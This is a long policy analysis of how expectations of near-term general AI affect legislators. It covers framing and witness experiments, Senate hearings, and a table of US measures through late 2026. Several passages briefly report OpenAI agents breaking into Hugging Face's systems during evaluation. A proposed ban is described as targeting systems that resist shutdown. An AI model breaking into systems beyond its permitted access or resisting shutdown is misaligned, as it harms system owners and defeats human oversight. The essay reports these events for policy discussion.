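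The experts attached no probabilities to these outcomes. This is a weakness because a treasury can't spend equally on every possible future, so somebody has to judge how likely each one is. If ministers don't make that judgment openly, officials will make it for them when they divide up the budget.

Lord Tarassenko drew a more definite conclusion from the report, telling the House that general-purpose AI was improving faster than anticipated. He asked for an expert group on what this meant for "progress towards general-purpose superintelligent AI". The phrase combines "general-purpose" AI, a term for models already on sale, with "superintelligent" AI, which doesn't exist. In reply, the government described its approach as "evidence-led" and again pointed to the AI Security Institute (Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence*).

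### What officials themselves believe

Official documents record what a committee or department agreed on, which may differ from what its members privately expect. Surveys of officials are rare. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local US policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Many felt poorly informed and underprepared to make decisions about AI, and most supported government oversight. The survey's main findings concern AI's effects and how to regulate it, not when general AI might arrive.

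City and county officials have little to do with policy on the most advanced models. The best evidence of national legislators' views is what they say in hearings and debates. This evidence probably exaggerates their interest in general AI, because the members who care about the subject are the ones who raise it. For example, Lord Hunt started two of the three House of Lords exchanges in early 2026.

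### Choosing between the approaches

| Approach | Example | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a date | White House, 2016; von der Leyen, 2025 | Deciding whether a slow project can finish in time | Goes out of date, and often lacks a defined event |
| Set a threshold | EU AI Act; California's SB 53 | Deciding which developers have legal duties | Measures computing, not ability |
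| Test models | UK AI Security Institute; its US counterpart | Finding dangerous abilities that exist now | Gives little warning of the next model |
| Plan for several scenarios | International AI Safety Report 2026 | Finding policies that fail if progress changes pace | Doesn't settle how much to spend on each |

These approaches suit different questions, and a government can use all of them. Dates are the hardest to avoid when a project takes many years. Von der Leyen could argue for a flexible budget without giving a date, but a government deciding whether to build a power station for data centres needs some estimate of electricity demand in the 2030s.

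Testing combines well with scenarios. Sarma and colleagues recommended triggers for revising plans, and officials can use test results as those triggers. Lord Tarassenko wanted the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research, to jointly convene a group that could have chosen them. Von der Leyen's plan for joint work with Canada and the UK on model evaluation and early warning could do something similar across borders. She also promised a meeting with AI companies but set no date for it.

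## Do framing and the choice of witnesses change what legislators attend to?

Framing and the choice of witnesses probably change what legislators attend to, but the evidence is thin. In political science, a frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects what the problem is and which solutions fit it. A few researchers have studied how frames and witnesses affect lawmakers' attention to AI. They found that stories interest legislators about as much as expert information does, and that only some ways of describing AI divide the parties. None of the studies below tested whether a predicted date for general AI, or a chart of progress towards it, changes a legislator's judgment.

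### What gets a legislator's office to click

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). They randomly assigned each office an email and registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

The six versions of the email combined three types of content with two frames, one about economic and international competition and the other about ethics and social effects. The first type told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition software. The second gave neutral facts with a fact sheet. The third, the control, only described the think tank and linked to its website.

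Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control, and stories raised it by 34 per cent. Schiff and Schiff concluded that stories were just as effective as expert information. They also report that the two frames, AI as a contest with China and AI as a threat to civil rights, did equally well regardless of party. This suggests that legislators' interest in AI is not limited to either concern.

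These percentages are relative. If 5 in 100 offices had engaged with the control email, for example, a 28 per cent increase would mean 6.4 in 100, and a 34 per cent increase 6.7. An advocate who emails thousands of offices would welcome that, but most offices would still not engage.

An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for a webinar on AI, or attended it. This is a reasonable measure of attention, but it doesn't show what anyone believed afterwards. The person clicking may have been an aide, and a legislator may open a fact sheet to argue with it. A story about a wrongful arrest is also a more tempting link than a think tank's home page, so some of the increase may come from curiosity.

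Small changes to an email can raise engagement without changing its argument. Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* describes four randomised trials with fact sheets on subjects such as COVID-19 and domestic violence. Putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line and choosing recipients by committee most often raised engagement. Higher engagement doesn't show that legislators were persuaded, so Schiff and Schiff go further than clicks can support when they call stories "at least as persuasive as expert information" in their summary for a general audience.

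The emails worked better in states that had not yet legislated on AI. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more overall, so for anyone who wants to inform lawmakers, the legislatures with the least help of their own are the hardest to reach.

### Which public messages Congress follows

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, asked whether members of Congress follow the public when they talk about AI. He collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to sort them into three frames: innovation and the economy, ethics and social effects, and competition between countries. A message could belong to more than one.

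In his main analysis, he estimated how many more AI tweets members of Congress sent in weeks when the public tweeted about AI one standard deviation more than usual (a standard deviation is a common measure of how much a quantity varies). The p-value in the table is the probability of finding a relationship at least this strong if none existed. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Frame | Average tweets a week by Congress | Extra tweets when the public tweets more | Increase | p-value |
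|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Congress had much less effect on the public, at around 2 per cent. A second model, which included the newspaper articles and looked for effects in later weeks, gave similar results. Schiff concluded that the public leads policymakers' attention to AI in general and to its economic side, but has no special influence on their attention to ethics.

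The conclusion about ethics is weaker than it sounds. The estimated effect for ethics is only a fifth of a tweet per week smaller than that for innovation, and members of Congress sent so few tweets that the study could easily have missed a modest influence. The result for competition is more convincing because the estimate is close to zero.

Over the three years, the share of members' AI tweets about ethics rose from almost zero to about half, and the share about competition rose from almost zero to about a quarter. Public tweets don't seem to explain either change, so members presumably got these concerns from elsewhere. Schiff suggests that on geopolitics they may listen only to military and foreign policy experts. State legislators take cues from national politicians as well as from their constituents, especially politically engaged partisans, according to CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers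 Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary of research at New York University.

Schiff warns that his results do not prove cause and effect. A dramatic news event could prompt the public and Congress to tweet in the same week without either influencing the other. People who write "#AI" are also unrepresentative of the public and probably keener on technology than most voters, which may be why only about 5 per cent of their tweets mentioned ethics. A tweet also requires far less of a member of Congress than a hearing or a vote.

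His data end three years before ChatGPT, and none of his frames concerns how soon more powerful AI might arrive. He notes that an "AI safety" frame has since become popular. Someone repeating the study could add a fourth list of keywords, such as "AGI", "superintelligence" and "by 2030", and check whether members of Congress adopt them from the public, the press or company executives.

### Frames that split the parties

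In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied what turns AI into a party issue. They surveyed 129 state legislators from 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and traced the debates over AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed on general questions. About two-thirds of all respondents wanted to start regulating AI now rather than wait. Asked whether AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern or would be easy to address, 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans said they were a major concern.

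Democrats and Republicans disagreed once the questions became specific. 67 per cent of Democrats supported formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Half the Democrats thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, but only 18 per cent of Republicans did. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI. That matters for proposals like Greg Brockman's in 2018, because a government needs people with the right expertise to measure AI progress.

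The Idaho case shows how a sponsor can reframe a bill to win votes. In 2019 Representative Chaney, a Republican, proposed a bill on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased. Opponents replied that the existing bail system was unfair and that bias in the software was only "a theoretical potential problem". Chaney then emphasized transparency, arguing that people should at least be able to see how the software weighs each factor, and the bill passed unanimously.

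But the bill changed along with the argument. The original would have required proof that the software was free of bias, while the final version only required its makers to open their records to the public. Legislators may have voted for it because it asked for less, regardless of how its sponsor described it. The Illinois case has the same problem. A 2019 law there required employers to tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews, and it had support from both parties. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race. The amendment raised a more divisive subject, but it also gave businesses more work.

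Jacobson and colleagues argue that AI policy began with bipartisan agreement and has since become more partisan. Their own cases only partly support this. AI policy in Illinois did become more partisan, but Colorado passed a law on AI in insurance on a party-line vote in 2021 and a stricter law on facial recognition with some Republican support in 2022. For the period after 2022, they rely on opinion polls and changes in federal policy. Fewer than 2 per cent of the legislators they contacted answered their survey, and 65 per cent of respondents were Republicans, compared with 54 per cent of all state legislators. They studied only bills that became law, so they could not tell whether party conflict had stopped others.

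If the general pattern holds, a vague warning that powerful AI is coming should appeal to both parties, but a bill with reporting duties and a new agency to enforce them may not. A legislator's agreement that the subject is urgent therefore doesn't reliably predict their vote.

### Who gets to testify

The two Colorado debates also had very different witnesses. In the insurance debate, 14 witnesses from insurance associations, chambers of commerce and insurance agencies opposed the bill or asked for radical changes, while 12 civil-rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. In the facial recognition debate, six academics spoke or wrote in favour of restrictions and only two witnesses opposed them, one from a trade association and one from the company Clearview AI.

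Jacobson and colleagues think the academics may help explain why Republicans did not unite against the second bill. Their survey fits this explanation. When legislators were asked which of seven groups to listen to on AI's ethical and social effects, those from both parties ranked academics second on average, but Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did.

The users of the technology also differed. Insurers were united against a law that would affect their prices, but the police were divided, and a representative of Colorado's police chiefs favoured a pause in buying facial recognition systems. Comparing two bills can't separate the influence of the academics from that of the police or the subject.

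Witnesses who call for regulation can have commercial motives too. The head of the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail, helped draft the Idaho bill and testified for it. Those companies lose business when courts release defendants without bail, and the software was meant to make such releases easier. His argument for transparency may have been right, but a legislator who assumed that industry always opposes regulation would have missed his commercial interest in the result.

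In Congress, committees decide whom to invite. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and, at one point, that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen. Elsewhere she says 21 people testified, which matches the list in her appendix. Counted by the categories she gives them there, the witnesses were:

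| Category | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry combined with academia or AI ethics research | 3 |
| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 |
| Academia, with no industry connection listed | 4 |
| Media companies and trade associations | 3 |
| Government | 1 |

Industry was the largest group, with eight of the 21 witnesses (38 per cent), but "overwhelmingly" is too strong. The share reaches 62 per cent only if it includes everyone with a past or partial connection to industry, such as William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and warned senators about companies like it. Three of the eight ran smaller firms and testified about election deepfakes, a subject on which their interests may differ from those of OpenAI or Microsoft.

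No witness on the list represented a trade union, a consumer organisation or a civil-rights group, although consumer and civil-rights groups were prominent in Colorado. A senator who attended all six hearings would have heard from people who build AI, study it or compete with it for readers, but hardly at all from people who had lost a job or been wrongly arrested because of it.

The choice of witnesses can also decide which forecasts members hear. The House Oversight hearing in September 2025 included both Samuel Hammond, who leaned towards 2029 for human-level AI, and the sceptic Nicol Turner Lee. If the committee had invited only one of them, its members would have left with a different impression of what experts believe. But nobody has compared otherwise similar hearings with different panels, so we don't know how long such an impression lasts or whether it affects a vote.

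### What gets lost between witness and senator

Leach grouped passages from 15 hours of testimony into themes. She found three beliefs that industry witnesses promoted and senators adopted: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead because the alternative is China. In her view, senators often dropped the uncertainty that witnesses had expressed.

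Her best example concerns benefits. At the first hearing, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he hoped to build tools that would one day help with climate change and curing cancer, and added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second hearing, Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, listed "enormously productive uses" that included curing cancer and technology to help stop climate change. This came close to presenting Altman's hope as something AI could already do. Blumenthal may have got the idea elsewhere, but if he got it from Altman, he left out the caveat, which was the most important part.

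Not every senator did this. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, spoke of "the positive potential of AI", which refers to what AI could do in the future. Witnesses also drop their own caveats when they speak, as Timothy Persons of the Government Accountability Office did in 2018.

Leach's other examples are weaker because the senators spoke before the industry representatives she quotes. She quotes William Dally of Nvidia saying that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have taken it from Dally's testimony. She also writes that senators took up the idea of national rivalry after industry representatives had laid it out. Her example is a remark by Senator Chris Coons about Chinese values, also from the first hearing, but the warning she quotes against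 the "Chinese model" came from a company head at the fifth. Senators and executives may have shared these beliefs from the start. Members of the House, for example, were worried about losing to China in 2018, long before these hearings.

The idea that AI is unstoppable has the most direct effect on policy, since it makes some laws look pointless. Blumenthal told the second hearing that some experts wanted a pause in AI development but "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the situation to a gold rush. Leach interprets this as a belief that nobody can slow AI down. Blumenthal may only have been making a political prediction that companies and Congress wouldn't agree to a pause. Two of the three witnesses at that hearing, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a letter calling for a pause, so his doubts did not come from hearing only one side.

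Russell also made the largest claim of benefit that Leach quotes, putting the cash value of general AI at at least $14 quadrillion "if we succeed". He is an academic with no industry connection in her list and one of the best-known critics of the companies' approach, so large promises about AI don't come only from people who sell it.

Leach is openly critical. She calls the senators' beliefs "(mis)understandings", and her introduction treats AI as a marketing term for machines that copy instead of learning. A critical researcher can still read transcripts accurately, but someone who expected general AI soon might have classed some of the same statements as reasonable forecasts. She appears to have coded all the transcripts herself and reports no check by a second reader. She doesn't count how often each theme came up, or how often senators kept a witness's caveats. Without a comparison, such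 as hearings with few industry witnesses, her study can't show that the witnesses caused the senators' beliefs.

Her study provides a good method for checking a claim like Blumenthal's. Anyone with the transcripts could list every forecast a witness made, find each time a member repeated it, and record whether the member kept the witness's conditions. A second reader who didn't know the purpose could then do the same. This would show whether members often drop qualifications or the memorable cases are unusual.

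### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics often argue that extinction warnings distract people from the damage AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment, recounts that the journal *Nature* told its readers in 2023 to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". A House of Lords committee had a similar worry about ministers in 2024.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this argument on the public in three preregistered online experiments. The experiments ran in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and the UK. Some participants read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, some read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and some read about benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone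 then rated AI's possible effects.

The headlines about survival raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

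This is good evidence that most people can worry about two things at once, but much weaker evidence about legislatures. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a committee that devotes its only AI hearing of the year to extinction has none left for biased hiring software. Officials also hear such warnings repeatedly over months, and from people they know. To test the argument on legislators, researchers would have to measure something scarce, such as hearing time, staff or money.

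### An experiment on dates and charts

Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how likely various outcomes were within ten years, but the headlines they varied described types of danger and benefit, not when general AI would arrive. The other studies did not vary timing either. So it is still unknown whether Brockman's comparison with Moore's law, or a chart of METR's time horizons, changes what a legislator thinks should be done.

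Researchers have run experiments on legislators' policy positions. Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, told the Niskanen Center that he spent a couple of years working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and briefed about 75 legislators on real bills. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and provided them at random, so he could compare legislators' positions with and without the information. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018) reports one such experiment.

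An experiment on timelines could use five groups. Every legislator would get the same short briefing on what AI can do now, and the groups would differ only in what came next:

| Group | Addition to the briefing |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing about timing |
| Bare date | One forecaster's year for general AI |
| Qualified date | The same year, with the definition used and a range of other forecasts |
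| Bare chart | METR's time horizons, described as rising faster than Moore's law |
| Qualified chart | The same chart, with the success rate, the type of task and the uncertainty |

All of the material would be accurate, so the researchers would not have to deceive any elected officials, though they should show everyone the full version at the end. They should recruit the legislators before assigning them to groups. If they emailed the five versions first and surveyed whoever replied, an alarming chart might draw more replies from worried legislators, and the groups would no longer be comparable.

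After the briefing, each legislator would say how likely general AI is by 2030 and by 2040, using a stated definition. A separate question would check understanding, for example by asking whether a 12-hour time horizon means that a model reliably completes 12-hour tasks. Legislators would then divide ten hypothetical hearings among current harms, competition with China and preparation for more capable systems, because rating each topic separately would not make them choose between topics. Finally, they would write a few sentences about the briefing for a colleague, and readers who didn't know the groups would count how many of the briefing's qualifications each summary included.

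The main difficulty is finding enough legislators. Each group would need about 390 people to give the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point difference on a yes-or-no question, such as support for a particular bill. Five groups would require almost 2,000 people, more than a quarter of all state legislators. The 129 who answered the survey by Jacobson and colleagues would make groups of about 26, enough to detect only differences of nearly 40 points. The study could not compare the same legislator across several bills, as Zelizer did, because someone who has seen the chart would still remember it when considering the next bill. A first study might therefore use only the control and the two chart groups, and recruit legislators at a national conference.

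Legislators also talk to each other. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) examines how they learn from staff briefings, colleagues' cues and group discussion. If members of the control group heard about the chart from colleagues, the experiment would underestimate its effect, so the researchers should recruit only a few people from any one legislature.

Legislators' later actions matter more than what they write that day. In a trial during the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers sent briefs to 3,034 state legislators and compared them with 1,016 who did not take part in the programme. The legislators who were sent briefs produced 24 per cent more social media posts using the language of COVID-19 research, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Researchers could count posts about general AI in the same way, then look at the bills each legislator sponsored in the next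 session.

The same design could test the choice of witnesses. Some legislators could watch a recorded hearing with only the witness who expects human-level AI by 2029, while others watch a version that also includes the sceptic. If adding the sceptic changed the dates legislators gave but not how they divided the ten hearings, committees could worry less about whose forecast they hear and more about who explains what to do.

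## What has the expectation of nearer general AI done to the policy agenda?

The expectation that general AI may be near has added new subjects to the policy agenda in Washington, above all AI systems that help build their successors. By early December 2026, it had led to very little law. Most sponsors don't mention a date for its arrival, and the rush of proposals in September 2026 followed a break-in by AI agents and a researcher's resignation, not a new forecast.

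People who expect general AI soon disagree about what to do. Some want the United States to build it first, others want to slow it down or ban it, and some mainly want the government to be ready.

One way to test whether the expectation caused a measure is to check whether its text or sponsors cite a timeline, a trend in what AI can do, or an event that has already happened. Politicians don't always give their real reasons, so it also helps to check the order of events. For example, an incident in July 2026 can't have prompted a bill introduced that June.

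| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Reason in the text or from sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| "Manhattan Project-like" programme, November 2024 | A commission's advice to Congress | Rivalry with China, and a general trend towards AGI |
| AGI Safety Act, June 2025 | Announced, not law | Danger, with no date |
| Pentagon AI futures committee, December 2025 | Law | A trend: the committee must analyse forecasts |
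| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Discussion draft | A trend ("advancing rapidly") and rivalry with China |
| FRONTIER Act, June 2026 | In the House, under revision | Emergency powers against "imminent catastrophic risk", with no date |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Introduced, with long odds | Loss of control, and the speed of progress |
| Senate select committee on AI, September 2026 | Requested by two senators | Events and a trend |
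| Joint select committee on automated AI research, late 2026 | A think tank's proposal | A "time-sensitive" threat |

### Building it first

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire general AI. The proposal comes first in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). Congress would fund leading AI, cloud and data centre companies and let the government sign multi-year contracts with them.

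The commission defined general AI as systems that match or exceed people "across all cognitive domains", and added that they would outperform the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equalled people would meet the first condition but not the second, which is closer to superintelligence. Contractors would need to know which condition the government was paying them to meet.

Two commissioners gave their reasons to the news site Axios (2025). Michael Kuiken said general AI seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to move first. He thought Americans should assume China's progress could surprise them at any time. He gave no date, but the case for signing large contracts now depends on general AI being close enough for them to matter.

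Axios also asked about the danger that people could lose control of such a system. Kuiken acknowledged risks along the way but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. His answer addresses who should own general AI, but ownership doesn't help if the owner can't control the system.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's recommendation probably owed more to rivalry with China than to any forecast. It comes from the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), which also warns about China's near monopoly on battery manufacturing. DeepSeek's R1 can't have prompted the recommendation, because the Chinese company released the model two months later.

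The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) opens instead with a proposal for a single agency to deal with China's evasion of export controls and sanctions. Limits on chip sales have also advanced further in Congress than other proposals for racing China on AI, though the White House has moved to allow more sales. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped.

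A government that expected general AI within a few years, and thought the first country to build it would dominate, would have a strong reason not to sell its rival the means to build it. The administration may have judged that the sales would keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology. Even so, its talk of a race doesn't show that it expected general AI that soon.

Congress pushed for tighter chip controls in November, after a scandal over Nvidia's links with China. Lau and colleagues describe one revised bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, under which companies could never sell their best chips to Chinese customers or let those customers use them remotely. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. The scandal and the long-standing rivalry with China are enough to explain this push, without any expectation of general AI.

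### The case against state laws

Opponents of state AI laws often say these would make America lose the AI race. *Washington is waking up to AGI*, from the newsletter Transformer, recounts that Congress seemed poised to pass a ten-year moratorium on state regulation in June 2025, the week Raja Krishnamoorthi announced his AGI Safety Act. A few days later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

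A ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, lasting until 2035, would have covered the dates for general AI that Samuel Hammond and Daniel Kokotajlo gave Congress, as well as both Metaculus dates. Anyone who believed those forecasts and supported the moratorium was asking the states not to regulate AI until after general AI had arrived, whether or not Congress passed anything in the meantime.

President Trump later signed an order that sought to block state AI rules. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, defended it to a House subcommittee in January 2026, arguing that only "deep-pocketed" technology companies could cope with a patchwork of laws, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026). In June, Representative Erin Houchin said America should not regulate itself "into falling behind China". She was supporting a draft bill that would stop states from regulating how companies develop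 the most advanced models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

Neither argument depends on general AI being near. A patchwork of laws is as much of a nuisance to a firm that sells software for screening job applicants as to one trying to build general AI, and people who think general AI is far off have opposed state laws too. The expectation that it is near may have made the China argument sound more urgent, but the campaign against state laws would probably have existed without that expectation.

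### Slowing it down or forbidding it

When Krishnamoorthi announced the AGI Safety Act, he said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be "released until we know it's safe". Three months later, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Department of Energy test advanced models before companies could deploy them. Both proposals, neither of which became law, came before the break-in at Hugging Face, so that incident can't explain them.

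Many more lawmakers joined the debate in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon left the industry after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving systems, according to AFP's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). The next day Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session of Congress on AI. Ro Khanna called for a new regulator like those for nuclear energy and aircraft, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

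The break-in had been public since July, which suggests that it took a person's warning, as well as the incident, to prompt the response. One policy adviser told the newspaper that most politicians were hearing from an actual researcher for the first time. Former employees of AI companies had testified two years earlier, but only to one Senate subcommittee, and their warnings had not spread as Coxon's did.

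On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most drastic bill. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The permanent ban set the bill apart, since others were already calling for a pause (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

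How soon the ban would apply depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. Cappelletti describes it as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists narrower criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems, and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down.

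Existing models arguably meet the first two of those criteria. METR thinks AI has already sped up Anthropic's research, and OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems. The ban could cover models already in use if meeting any one criterion is enough, but it might not apply for years if a system must meet all of them. The law firm also describes the bill as barring the release of superintelligence. That would be much weaker than a ban on building it, because systems can do damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did during a test.

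The ban and the pause rest on different assumptions about timing. A ban on superintelligence would require giving up little until someone was close to building it, whereas a pause would stop work at once. Supporters of a pause therefore need to believe that the danger is close, or at least that Congress would be too slow once it was. Phil Aroneanu, whose group Irreplaceable campaigns for a halt, makes the second argument, telling the Associated Press that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

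AI companies have asked for limits too. The calls to "pace the frontier" began with an essay that Dario Amodei published on 12 September. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on 30 November he went further and called for a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself. Anthropic would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new leading model to improve its successors.

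Six weeks is about half a doubling at METR's fastest estimate for time horizons. If the model's release slipped by that much, its horizon would be a little over a quarter shorter than it would otherwise have been on that date. Such a small delay would be hard to see in METR's data.

On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". In 2018 Brockman had told Congress that he didn't think people could do much to change the timeline. He and Altman now wanted companies to show that their safeguards were adequate before going beyond each new level of ability, under shared standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind. The day after their statement, Amazon unveiled a large new model that customers can download and modify, an example of why voluntary restraint by two companies may not slow the industry much.

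### Preparing for it

The clearest example of general AI in enacted law is the Pentagon's AI futures steering committee. The committee must make policy, analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of technologies that could lead to general AI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and consider how people could override advanced systems, according to the law's full text in AGORA. It must meet at least every three months and publish the unclassified part of its report.

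This is the only measure in the table that gives forecasts a formal role. The drafters told officials to compare different time horizons, so they didn't have to choose between 2028 and 2050 themselves. They left general AI undefined, though an earlier version had defined it as AI with the potential "to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", according to the legal site Lawfare. Without that definition, two committee members could read the same forecast and disagree about whether it concerned general AI.

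The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027. Kokotajlo's April date for an automated coder, both Metaculus dates and the expert panel's median all fall after that. An expiry date forces Congress to check whether the committee is useful, but if Congress didn't renew it, on most forecasts the Pentagon would lose its planning group before general AI arrived.

The section became law months before the incidents of 2026, so expectation is a more plausible cause here than for most later measures. ARI, an advocacy group that counted the section among its policy wins, presented it as preparation for "tomorrow's AI risks". The section also had an easy route through Congress because it was part of the defence act. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that this is one of the few bills members regard as essential every year. Members who had never thought about general AI could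 therefore vote for the section while funding the armed forces. This act contained nearly two dozen AI provisions. Negotiators from both chambers included the committee in their compromise text, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025).

Others want preparation to go well beyond a committee. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes prize competitions for verification technology, a fully verifiable data centre and government research programmes. Verification here means checking what AI chips are being used for. A country could use this technology to monitor a rival, whether the two had agreed to slow down or were racing. The think tank also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring a rival's computing power without its cooperation.

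### The case against acting on the expectation

House Speaker Mike Johnson warned in September that if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He wanted lawmakers to treat AI as they had treated earlier technologies. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In March the White House had asked Congress for laws on child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education, none of which depends on general AI.

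The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", comparable with electricity or the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades because organisations change slowly. They want governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse. They think drastic restrictions aimed at superintelligence could make matters worse by concentrating control of AI in a few hands.

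Adoption will probably be slow, but that offers little protection from a system that causes harm before anyone has adopted it. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was still evaluating them. Uncertainty about when general AI will arrive is a stronger argument against a pause than against a rule that requires companies to report serious incidents. A pause would delay useful products immediately, even if general AI turned out to be forty years away, while a reporting rule is useful for ordinary AI too.

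The record of autumn 2026 also fits poorly with the claim that general AI distracts Congress from present problems. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes provisions to protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. Voters had just approved more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres. No bill on superintelligence had come nearly as far. Talk of superintelligence clearly had not driven present problems off the agenda, though members might have done more about them without it.

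Not every committee had changed its focus, either. The House Science Committee, which had held the 2018 hearing on general AI, held its *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) on 1 December, the day after Amodei asked for a speed limit. It was about how AI was improving American lives and advancing discovery.

### An accord and an election

The White House accepted superintelligence as a subject for policy in late September, when Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Two weeks earlier, Trump had dismissed the need for guardrails. The Associated Press describes the accord as voluntary and mostly concerned with steps such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, although it leaves room for later regulation.

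Some senators also wanted an agreement with China. Chris Van Hollen had called for an urgent dialogue on safety and testing before talks between the two countries in September. On 23 September, he and Ben Ray Luján urged Trump to negotiate standards for developing, testing and using the most advanced models, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). Like Kuiken, they saw China as a rival, but they thought the United States would need its cooperation.

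Democrats then won both chambers in the elections of 3 November, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Because the figure combines the two subjects, it does not show how many voters were worried about general AI and how many were angry about, for example, their electricity bills.

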